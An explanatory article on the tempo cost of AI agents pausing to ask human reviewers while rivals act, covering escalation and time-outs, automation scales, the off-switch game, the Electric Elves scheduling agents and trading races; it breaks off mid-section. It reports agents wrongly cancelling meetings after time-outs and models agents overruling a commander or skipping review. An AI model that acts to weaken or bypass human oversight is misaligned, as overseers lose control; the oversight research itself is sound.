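# The cost of pausing to ask a human when rival AI agents act at once

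## What happens when an AI agent stops to ask a human?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, send messages, place orders or change settings. Many agents wait for a person's approval before taking some actions. This guards against mistakes, but in some settings other parties keep acting during the wait, and a growing number of them use AI agents too. For example, traders compete for the same price, advertisers bid for the same slot on a web page, and intruders move through a network while its defenders confer. Whether the person's answer is worth waiting for depends partly on how much the others can do before it arrives.

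Suppose an agent guards a company's network. At 2:14 a.m., someone logs in to an accountant's account with the correct password, from a country where the accountant has never worked. The accountant may be travelling, or a thief may have the password. If the agent cuts the account off, it either stops a thief at once or locks out the accountant the night before a filing deadline. If it asks the security analyst on call, it can avoid locking out the accountant by mistake, but the account stays open while the analyst wakes up.

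The agent makes a *pause to ask* when it holds the action until the analyst answers. The analyst is the *reviewer*, the human whom the agent asks to approve, refuse or choose. *Response time* runs from the agent's request to the reviewer's usable answer, including the time the reviewer takes to notice the request. *Tempo cost* is the value lost because rivals or events move on while the agent waits. Here, it is whatever a thief copies or breaks before the answer comes. Even a response time of an hour has a tempo cost of zero if the visitor turns out to be the accountant.

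Someone at the company has to decide beforehand which cases go to a human, to whom, how long the agent waits and what it does if nobody replies. This procedure is called *escalation*. The *time-out* is when the agent stops waiting, and the *default action* is what it does then, which in this case could be to lock the account or to leave it open. The agent may also be able to take a *holding action*, a minor, reversible step that slows the rival or limits the harm while the reviewer decides, such as blocking downloads and payments while leaving the session running.

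The company could also have dealt with the question days earlier. Its head of security might have approved locking any account that logs in from a new country at night, unless the owner is on a list of travelling staff. This is *pre-authorisation*, which is human approval given in advance for a defined class of actions under stated conditions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three such arrangements in a user study. All participants supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. In one condition they approved or denied every action, in another a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them, and in the third they wrote standing rules before the assistant started. The model referred 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task, so the assistant paused 10 times instead of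 18. The other three referrals concerned actions within the task, but they were not necessarily wasted. A user who requested an airport ride may still want the assistant to check before booking it.

### Where the time goes

A pause has five parts: the reviewer notices the request, understands it, decides, and sends the answer, and then the agent acts. In the login case, using invented but plausible times, the analyst's phone rings within a second. The analyst takes four minutes to wake up and reach a laptop, five to read the log and check the travel calendar, and one to decide. Pressing the button and locking the account take a second each. The total is about ten minutes, of which the machines account for a few seconds, so faster machines would save almost no time.

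Software can do more to shorten the human parts of the pause. It can call a second analyst if the first doesn't answer within a minute, or send the request to an office where it is daytime. It can have the evidence ready, including earlier logins, the accountant's calendar and a list of the files the visitor has opened, and it can offer two clear choices instead of an open question. It cannot make the decision, because then no human would have reviewed the request.

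A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, takes a harder line in an opinion article. The article uses the OODA loop, a military model that divides a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The writer argues that AI can compress the first two steps to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a human makes the decision. This is right about the judgement itself, but AI compresses only its own observing and orienting. The reviewer still has to do both, and in the login example they take nine of the ten minutes. A good part of the time attributed to human decision-making is therefore spent on notification and reading, which better design can reduce.

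It cannot reduce them to zero, because the human's answer has to be useful. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires people to know what an agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and intervene in time. They point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. An analyst who receives only the message "suspicious login, lock account?" could reply in ten seconds, but the reply would add little to the agent's own suspicion. This is why the definition of response time includes the word "usable".

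A usable answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. The analyst approves the lock at 2:24 based on what the log showed at 2:19. If the thief has moved to a second account in the meantime, the lock no longer solves the problem, and the agent must either ask again or act on an approval that does not fully cover the new situation.

### The scale of automation and the veto window

People who work with automated systems often distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must approve an action before it happens, from a human *on the loop*, who watches and can stop it. The distinction descends from a more detailed scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which laid out ten levels between full human control and full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the levels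 roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
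| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human |

For an agent with rivals, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the reviewer is asleep, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6 once the *veto window*, the fixed time in which a human can stop it, has passed. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) makes the same distinction in a five-level scale for weapons, between a level where the program selects a target and a human must approve the attack, and the next level, where the human has only a restricted time to veto it.

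At level 5, the agent waits until the reviewer responds, however long that takes. Call this time R. At level 6, it waits for the length of the window, W, or for the shorter of R and W if the reviewer can release the action early. The window's appeal is that it limits the wait, but a veto counts only if R is less than W. If an analyst needs ten minutes and the window is one minute, the action always goes ahead, so level 6 works like level 7 with a minute's delay.

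Response times vary, so the useful measure is the share of answers that arrive within the window. If half of an analyst's answers come within five minutes and nine in ten within twenty, a five-minute window gives the analyst a real veto in half of all cases. A twenty-minute window raises that share to nine in ten, but adds fifteen minutes to the wait for every action the analyst does not release early. Only faster answers can both give the analyst a veto in more cases and reduce the delay.

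The choice of default action can also unintentionally move an agent along the scale. Suppose an agent asks for approval and gets no answer within five minutes. If it then does nothing, it still has a human in the loop. If it acts, it has a veto window, even if its operator calls it human approval.

The scale ranks who decides, but it doesn't account for what a third party does in the meantime. It grew out of work with underwater manipulator arms, where murk and signal delays slow the operator down but no opponent gains from it. Ben Shneiderman objected to the scale for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he called it "mind-limiting" because a single line forces a choice between automation and human control. He treats them as two separate dimensions and wants a high degree of both. Pre-authorisation is a good example of why that helps. An agent that locks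 an account at once and reports it afterwards is at level 7, yet a human had time to think when choosing the class of actions and the conditions.

A newer scheme, proposed in the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), sorts agents into five tiers by who takes over when they cannot continue. In the middle tier, T2, a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, and the draft places the risk of this tier in the handoff. The login agent belongs here. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks whatever lies outside set limits, and the agent falls back to a tested safe state. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable, which would mean that asking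 is not always the cautious choice. This is their judgement, and they give no incident data to support it.

### How long is a ten-minute wait?

Competitors may act on very different timescales. The figures below are round numbers, and the last column counts back-to-back events.

| Event | Rough duration | Number in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Message to or from a stock exchange | Microseconds | Hundreds of millions |
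| Online advertising auction | A tenth of a second | 6,000 |
| Human reaction to a simple signal | A quarter of a second | 2,400 |
| Start of a language model's reply | Two seconds | 300 |
| Human approval | Minutes to hours | One, or none |

The language-model figure comes from *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), an experiment that used two seconds as a practical lower bound because current models rarely respond in under one second. An agent that has to consult a language model before each move is therefore too slow for the top two rows, even without a human reviewer. Simpler programs make the individual moves there, as in card-fraud screening, where a model approves or declines within milliseconds under pre-set rules, according to Hsu and colleagues. A human can still write or change those rules, but cannot usefully approve each decision.

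Approval takes minutes or hours because the reviewer is usually doing something else and has to work out what the question is. Human reflexes add little to the delay, since people react in a quarter of a second when they are watching for a signal and already know what to do.

Measurements of how long people take to answer an agent are harder to find than measurements of the agents themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and it stopped to get approval or confirmation in 11% of cases. Anthropic sells the product, and its own model sorted the reasons into categories. The study timed the agent's work but not how long users took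 to answer, and the time lost by pausing depends on that wait.

For a large share of agents, the length of the pause hardly matters, because delay is a problem in contests and emergencies, and much of what agents do involves neither. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and a further 17% had no explicit limit. Agents in 15 of the 20 case studies could run in the background, on jobs such as preparing requests for insurance approval. These figures measure how long users let an agent take, not how long an agent can wait for a reviewer, but work that can run overnight can usually wait for a human's approval too.

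### Losing a race and being exploited

The concern that humans are too slow covers two different worries. In the login case, suppose first that a thief has bought a password and is copying files as fast as the connection allows. The thief knows nothing about the company's procedures and would do the same if the agent never asked anyone. The company loses files in proportion to its delay.

A thief could exploit the pause by knowing that the agent asks before it locks an account, that one analyst is on call at night, and that the default after fifteen minutes without an answer is to leave the account open. The thief could strike at night, perhaps after setting off forty false alarms so that the real request sits at the bottom of the analyst's list. If the default were to lock the account, the thief could instead use suspicious logins to lock out the staff who might notice the theft.

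How much an agent loses by pausing to ask a human depends partly on whether its rival would behave differently if it learned the agent's escalation rule. If the rival wouldn't, the loss depends on the length of the delay and the rival's ordinary speed, and a shorter response time reduces it. If the rival would, it also influences when pauses happen and how long they last, so an average response time measured on quiet days understates the loss. Against a fixed defence, knowing the rule can't reduce what the rival is able to take, and may increase it, because the rival can always ignore the rule and race as before.

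The Cipher Brief's argument is entirely of the first kind. Its central case is an attacker whose AI builds an exploit for a newly found software flaw within minutes, while the defender's fix waits for a reviewer. The attacker would be just as fast if the defender had no reviewer. The case supports the claim that review can make a defender respond too late, but it isn't evidence that anyone has learned to exploit the review itself.

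Records of a single incident will often fit both accounts, since in each the intruder acted while the analyst was still reading. Telling them apart requires changing the time-out, the default action or the hours of cover and checking whether the rival's timing changes too.

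## When is a human's answer worth the wait?

Asking is worthwhile when the reviewer's answer improves the decision by more than the wait costs. Suppose a factory's purchasing agent finds a second-hand machine at a good price. There is an 80% chance that the machine fits the production line, in which case buying it gains the factory $125,000. If it doesn't fit, buying it loses the factory $150,000. Buying at once is therefore worth $70,000 on average (0.8 × $125,000 − 0.2 × $150,000). The factory's engineer can always tell from the drawings whether the machine fits. If the agent asks, the factory buys only if the machine fits, which is worth $100,000 on average (0.8 × $125,000). The engineer's answer adds $30,000, so the agent should wait for it if waiting costs less than that.

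### If waiting were free

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the same choice for a different purpose. They wanted to know when an AI system would leave its own off switch alone. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure of U, the action's value to her. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between letting the human choose and making its own best guess:

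Δ = E[value when the human chooses] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so Δ can never be below zero. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For the purchasing agent, Δ is 100 − 70 = 30. If the agent were 99% sure the machine fits, Δ would shrink to 1.5, but asking would still be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information cannot make a decision worse on average.

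The result depends on the human choosing well. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler an off switch. For a human who sometimes errs, and a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is the slope of π. The term before the minus sign is large when the robot is unsure and the human reliably tells good actions from bad ones. The term after it is the loss from a human who overrides the robot at random. In the factory, if the engineer gets one case in ten wrong, in either direction, the value of asking falls from 100 to 87, so the answer adds 17 instead of 30.

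*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different approach to reach a similar conclusion, that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the original finding that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

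The payoffs in the off-switch game don't depend on how long the human takes. With even a small penalty for delay, deferring is no longer guaranteed to be better, and is better only while the penalty stays below a threshold. The agent that is 99% sure of the machine should stop asking once the wait lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, however good the engineer is.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) works out such a threshold for a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the operator on the floor can't see. For an operator who minds accidents, the average loss from going ahead is 840. The loss from asking is 100. The robot doesn't know whether this operator minds accidents that much. Asking is better if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%,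 and the robot puts it at 50%.

Before hearing from the robot, the operator in the example thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard, so the fast retrieval looks worth +49 to her. If she doesn't treat the question itself as a warning, she will approve the retrieval. The robot then gains nothing by asking, and the load comes down. Even a perfectly informed agent gains nothing by pausing if the reviewer relies on what she already believed.

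Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking a human, with a penalty for asking. Overman and Bayati trained two language models to play the agent and the human in tasks that required tools, and the pair learned to use oversight at risky steps and little elsewhere. Tong's model and *The Oversight Game* both treat the penalty for asking as fixed. In both, nothing else changes while the human decides, so an answer after two hours carries the same penalty as one after two seconds.

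### A cost that grows with the wait

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, had put time into the calculation much earlier, for software assistants in an office. Their model has four parts:

- Q(t), the expected quality of a decision that a given person or agent makes at time t, counting both the chance of a mistake and its cost.
- P(t), the probability density of an answer at time t. It can allow for a person who never answers.
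- C(t), the cost of having gone without a decision until time t.
- An action that buys time, with a price and an amount. Postponing a meeting by fifteen minutes, for example, annoys people a little but leaves fifteen more minutes to find out who is coming.

Leaving aside the option to buy time, the expected utility of a plan is

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − C(t)] dt

For every moment at which an answer might arrive, this takes the quality of the decision minus the cost of the wait so far, and weights the result by the chance that the answer arrives then. If the human has control until time T and the agent decides after that, the integral splits in two:

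EU = ∫₀^T P(t) × [Q_human(t) − C(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − C(T)]

Scerri and colleagues write plans as strings of letters. Under A, the agent decides at once. Under H, it hands the decision to the human and waits indefinitely. Under H(5)A, it gives the human five minutes and then decides for itself. Under HDA, it asks the human, acts to gain more time if no answer comes (the D step), and decides for itself if there is still no answer. The D step is the closest their model comes to a holding action.

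None of these plans is best in every case. The agent should take the decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds what the human's better judgement would add. If the human is equally likely to answer in any given minute and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because the expected remaining wait is the same after an hour as it was at the start.

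Buying time is worthwhile when it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than it adds. In the version where costs grow exponentially, it helps most with reviewers who answer at a moderate speed. A fast reviewer answers before the extra time matters, and one who rarely answers won't use it.

### The Electric Elves

The model grew out of a system that had gone wrong, a set of personal agents called Electric Elves at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. About ten people in a research group used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each person's agent rescheduled meetings, volunteered its owner for presentations and ordered lunch. Its most common and hardest decision was whether to tell colleagues that the owner would not make it to a meeting on time.

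An early version learned from its owner's past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, so when the owner didn't reply, colleagues sat in the meeting room and nobody told them anything. The researchers then added a five-minute time-out, after which the agent decided for itself. When one time-out expired, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Some failures weren't about waiting. One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director after overgeneralising from earlier cases, and another postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

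A five-minute time-out was a poor choice for much of the working day. Owners took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but an hour on a handheld device. If response times follow the exponential distribution that Scerri and colleagues assumed, a five-minute time-out catches 63% of the answers from the office and only 8% of those from a handheld. When owners were away from their desks, the agent therefore usually waited five minutes and then decided without them. It could also choose a drastic default action such as cancelling, when postponing would have done less harm.

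Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of each plan from rough estimates for their office. In these calculations, H followed by A means that the agent takes over at the best moment, not after a fixed five minutes.

| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, owner in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, owner away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
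| Large meeting, owner in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, owner away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge losses under H come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The other columns are more informative. Asking with a sensible time-out nearly triples the value of the decision about a small meeting when the owner is in the office, but adds nothing when the owner is away and many people are waiting.

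The researchers replaced the learned rules with a planner that looks ahead to possible answers, silences and later actions, and weighs their downsides. It could postpone a meeting once, for longer, and then ask again instead of cancelling. The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and, according to Scerri and colleagues, never repeated the failures above. The researchers were reporting on their own system, were among its users and had no comparison group, but the earlier failures are specific enough to be convincing. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better timing and how much from giving proper weight to the harm of a wrong cancellation.

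The planner turned out to be unnecessary for choosing a presenter for the research meeting. The agents made this choice by auction, and the stakes and the pattern of bids hardly varied from week to week. Three lines of code were enough to ask the human and take over after a set time, and they closed the auctions at nearly the same time as the planner did. A simple time-out can work well if response times and stakes are stable. It failed for meetings because an owner's response time could go from five minutes to an hour when the owner left the office.

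Scerri and colleagues also gradually raised the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting and counted the situations in which the planner would ask a human. The count rose and then fell. The agent doesn't need to ask when the penalty is low, because its mistakes do little harm, and it can't risk a slow reply when the penalty is very high. An agent that asks less as the stakes rise may therefore be working correctly, though its owner may find this alarming.

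### A race against one rival

A rival can end the contest in a single move, whereas colleagues in a meeting room get annoyed gradually and want the agent to succeed. Suppose a second buyer is looking at the factory's machine, and the factory gets nothing if that buyer moves first. The agent can buy instantly. The engineer takes an average of m minutes to answer, and the rival takes an average of r minutes to buy. Both times are exponentially distributed, so the chance that the engineer answers in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited, and the same is true of the chance that the rival buys.

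The engineer answers before the rival moves with probability r/(r + m). Asking is therefore worth 100 × r/(r + m), against 70 for buying at once, and it pays only if

m/r < 100/70 − 1 ≈ 0.43

If the rival takes 30 minutes on average, asking the engineer is better than buying immediately only when the engineer's mean response time is below about 13 minutes. With a mean of 5 minutes, asking is worth about 86. With a mean of 20 minutes, the engineer is still faster than the rival on average, but asking is worth only 60, so the agent should buy without asking.

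Now suppose the agent pays a deposit of 5, which makes the seller one-fifth as likely to sell to someone else in any given minute. The mean time until a rival buys rises from 30 minutes to 150. The table shows the effect of this holding action for reviewers of different speeds.

| Engineer's mean response time | Ask | Ask, with deposit | Buy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97 | 94 | 70 |
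| 5 minutes | 86 | 92 | 70 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 83 | 70 |
| 60 minutes | 33 | 66 | 70 |

The deposit is a waste of money if the engineer answers within about two minutes on average. For slower answers it helps, and it raises the longest response time worth waiting for from 13 minutes to 50. The gain over the best alternative is largest when the reviewer would otherwise be slightly too slow to be worth asking. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern for postponed meetings. These results assume that some step can slow the rival this much at so low a price.

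The threshold of 0.43 is a product of the chosen numbers. If the human's choice is worth h, the agent's own choice a, and coming second L, asking pays when

m/r < (h − a)/(a − L)

The numerator is what the reviewer adds, and the denominator is what the agent loses if the rival acts first. If coming second is still worth 50, because a similar machine is for sale elsewhere, it is worth asking a reviewer who takes 45 minutes. If losing the race does damage, for a value of −100, the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 5 minutes. The limit also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. With the engineer who gets one case in ten wrong, h is 87, and the limit in the original race drops from 13 minutes to 7. These values must come from measuring how well reviewers and agents decide.

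The acceptable wait is proportional to the rival's average time. If the rival needs one second on average, the reviewer would have to answer within 0.43 seconds. People need more than half that time just to react to a simple signal, so the reviewer would have no time to look at a drawing.

Errors in the agent's estimates can do as much harm as a slow reviewer. If the agent overrates its judgement and values its own choice at 90 instead of 70, it will refuse to wait for anyone who takes longer than about 3 minutes. When the engineer needs 5 minutes, the agent will buy at once and earn the true 70, although asking would have been worth 86. An agent that overestimates the rival's speed makes the same mistake. In the off-switch game, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so neither error would stop it from asking a perfect reviewer unless it became completely certain.

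### When to stop waiting

A time-out looks like a sensible compromise between asking and acting. In the race above it gains nothing. Let V be the value of waiting without limit. If the agent stops waiting after T minutes and buys the machine itself, provided it is still for sale, the plan is worth

V + (70 − V) × e^(−T/m − T/r)

This always lies between V and 70. For the 5-minute engineer, a five-minute time-out lowers the value from 86 to 81, because the agent sometimes gives up on an answer that was worth waiting for. For the 20-minute engineer, the same time-out gives 67, which is better than waiting without limit but worse than buying at once. The agent learns nothing new from five minutes of silence, as in Scerri and colleagues' result for wait costs that don't accelerate.

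Usually, however, the agent learns something from silence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the 5-minute engineer is away and won't answer. After five minutes without a reply, the chance that she is at her desk has fallen from 80% to about 60%, and it keeps falling. If she is there, waiting one more minute gives the agent a one-in-five chance of an answer worth 30 more than its own guess. Waiting that minute also carries a one-in-thirty chance of losing 70 to the rival. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance that she is there has fallen to 39%, after about 9 minutes.

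| Time-out | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0 (buy at once) | 70.0 |
| 2 minutes | 73.8 |
| 5 minutes | 76.5 |
| 9 minutes | 77.4 |
| 20 minutes | 75.6 |
| 30 minutes | 73.7 |
| None | 68.6 |

Asking with a time-out is clearly better than buying at once, but asking without one is slightly worse. The exact length matters less than having a time-out at all, since anything from 5 to 20 minutes comes within 2 points of the best. If the agent could see from a calendar whether the engineer was in, it would wait for her only when she was there and otherwise buy immediately, which would raise the value to about 83.

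A known deadline also makes asking safer. Suppose the rival buyer will sign at exactly 3 p.m., 30 minutes from now. The agent can wait for an answer until just before then and still buy the machine itself, so it risks nothing by asking. Even with the 20-minute engineer, asking is now worth 93. It was worth only 60 when the rival took 30 minutes on average but could sign at any moment, so most of the loss in that case came from not knowing when the rival would sign.

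Waiting until the last moment requires precise timing, which planners like the one in Electric Elves handle badly because they divide time into steps. If the steps are coarse, the planner can miss the moment when it should take over, but making them finer greatly increases the number of situations it has to plan for. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) avoids the steps by calculating the value of each option as a continuous function of the time left.

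The method was tested on a simulated city fire, where a human commander and six fire-engine agents divided the engines among several fires before the flames spread. On average, the human made better decisions but took about 3 seconds, while the agents needed half a second. The resulting plan left the decision with the human while more than 3.6 seconds remained, only slightly longer than the human's average response time, and then gave it to the agents.

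Schurr and colleagues also stopped assuming that a human's answer is final. If the agents thought the commander's order was a mistake, they could spend time resolving the disagreement before carrying it out. In 50 runs per setting, with a program standing in for the commander and 8.7 seconds until the fires spread, resolving disagreements saved more buildings than always obeying or always overruling the commander. The advantage shrank as resolving a disagreement took longer, because the fires were more likely to spread in the meantime.

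## How much does a pause cost in financial trading?

In the race for the factory's machine, the agent could wait for an engineer who answered within about 13 minutes, because the rival needed half an hour on average to buy. On a stock exchange, a rival program may respond in a few millionths of a second. No human can answer that quickly, so an agent that asks before such a trade always loses the race. However, the loss on each trade is usually small, and many trading decisions are not races.

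### How a price goes stale

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The highest price a buyer offers is the *bid*, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the *ask*. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. A new order that matches a standing offer trades immediately at that offer's price.

Many of the standing offers, or *quotes*, come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference. Suppose a share is worth $100. A market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $99.90 each and to sell 100 at $100.10. An investor who accepts either offer pays 10 cents a share for the convenience, so the market maker earns $10.

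Now the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, which makes the share worth $101:

1. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.10 is now *stale*, meaning that its price no longer reflects public information.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. Other firms have seen the same jump and send orders to buy at $100.10.
3. If the cancellation reaches the exchange first, nobody trades. If a buy order arrives first, the buyer pays $100.10 for shares worth $101 and gains $90, which the market maker loses.

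*Latency arbitrage*, or sniping, means taking a quote before its owner can update it. The winner doesn't need to know anything the others don't. If the market maker's agent asks a human before cancelling, a sniper buys the shares before the reviewer notices the request. A sniper's agent that asks before buying loses the shares to another firm.

Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, use a model that puts a price on being slow. When news sets off a race, a slow market maker loses its stale quote with certainty. If there are N equally fast firms and one of them is the market maker, it cancels in time once in every N races. The gap between bid and ask, s, settles where a slow market maker breaks even:

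λ_invest × s/2 = λ_public × L

Here λ_invest is how often investors trade, λ_public is how often public news moves the price, and L is the loss when a sniper takes the quote. In the example, nine investor trades per price jump would earn the market maker just enough to cover one sniping loss, since 9 × $10 = 1 × $90. With six fast firms, a fast market maker is sniped in five races out of six, so it loses $75 per jump on average and keeps $15. If its agent starts asking a human before every cancellation, it loses every race and no longer keeps the $15. A sniper whose agent asks first also loses an average of $15 per jump, because it gives up a one-in-six chance of winning $90.

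A slow market maker can therefore stay in business, because investors cover its losses by paying a wider spread. But the slow firm in this model is still a machine that can update its quotes between price jumps. An agent that had to wait ten minutes for a human to approve each new quote could not keep up even with gradual price changes.

### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data doesn't show these races because it contains only messages that changed the order book. It includes the winner's trade but not the losers' attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) points out that public data feeds therefore understate the competition.

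Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the UK's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. They include the exchange's replies telling firms that were too late that their order to buy immediately or not at all had expired, or that their cancellation had been rejected.

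Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have reacted to the first. The allowed gap was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
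| Races per FTSE 100 share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About half a tick (the smallest price step), or £2 |
| Races won by a taker / by a cancellation | About 90% / 10% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
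| Total value per year, UK shares | About £60 million |
| Total value per year, shares worldwide | About $5 billion |

Coincidence cannot explain how often these races occur. If messages arrived at random, each FTSE 100 share would have two messages on the same side of the book within 200 microseconds of each other between one and two times a day, not 537 times. The margins are so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one and got ahead only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

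In the model, a slow firm is certain to lose its quote. The data fit this fairly well. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the quotes that changed hands in races, but won only about 20% of races. However, these firms were not all equally slow, and some did cancel in time.

The worldwide estimate is much less certain than the London counts. Aquilina and colleagues applied the London rate, 0.42 pence of race profit for every £100 traded, to trading volumes on other exchanges, whose rules and technology differ. The total ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year, depending on how long a window they allowed for a race. These figures leave out currencies, bonds and futures. Budish had co-written an earlier proposal to end these races by changing how exchanges work, so he had a stake in showing that they were expensive.

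Even if the $5 billion figure is right, it measures what the winners of races gain, mostly by beating other machines, rather than the cost of human review. Once a sniper has taken a firm's quote, the firm loses the same amount on it whether it was a thousandth of a second late or ten minutes late. A firm that already loses nearly all of its races would therefore lose little more in them by adding a human reviewer, while the few firms that currently win have the most to lose.

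A reviewer could in principle prevent some bad trades, since in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But even a quarter-second human reaction is more than 5,000 times as long as the median time margin between winning and losing a race.

### Faster since 2015

The London data are more than ten years old. Newer studies measure how quickly firms react but don't count the losers of each race. They suggest that people have even less chance of winning now. In London in 2015, the fastest traders took 29 microseconds to respond to a message from the exchange. On Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, around ten firms now respond in under 2.83 microseconds, according to *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) by Deutsche Börse, which owns Eurex. That is within 43 billionths of a second of the minimum that Deutsche Börse says its network allows, 2.787 microseconds.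 The fastest firms start sending a reply before they have finished reading the message, and redirect it to a dead address if the rest of the message doesn't interest them.

In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp (who works for Deutsche Börse) sorted traders by speed using Eurex index futures data from January to August 2025. Excluding the network's fixed delay, the fastest group mostly reacted in 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds and the next group in 4.4 to 4.8. For everyone else, the middle half of the times lay between 107 and 218 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). That last range may not reflect true reaction times, because the method treats each order as a reaction to the most recent trade. A person who had been considering an order for an hour would appear to have reacted in a fraction of a second.

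Speed also limits how much computation a machine can do before it trades. The fastest group uses specialised chips that can check simple conditions, such as whether a price has crossed a threshold, but can't run complex programs. Taibi and colleagues found that the second group's orders better predicted the price 15 seconds later. These firms gave up a few microseconds to make a better decision. Asking a human reviewer involves the same kind of trade-off, but with a much longer delay.

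American futures trade at similar speeds. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) studied more than a year of data for a contract on the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other, while a trading system needed about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book. Maciejewski develops trading software. He did not measure whether the transactions came from traders racing each other.

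A firm that slows down while its rivals do not risks being sniped, which means that faster traders act on its outdated quotes before it can cancel them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm pays for speed to protect itself, although all of them could save the money if none did. Exchanges could reduce the advantage of speed, for example with batch auctions or speed bumps.

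### When a slower model earns more

Language models are far too slow for these races, but some researchers have tested them in slower trading contests. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trading simulation called HFTBench. Each agent starts with $10,000 and sees the same market data once a second. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the agents decide whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gives faster agents better prices. The researchers used Nvidia and Amazon share prices from a single day, 5 August 2024.

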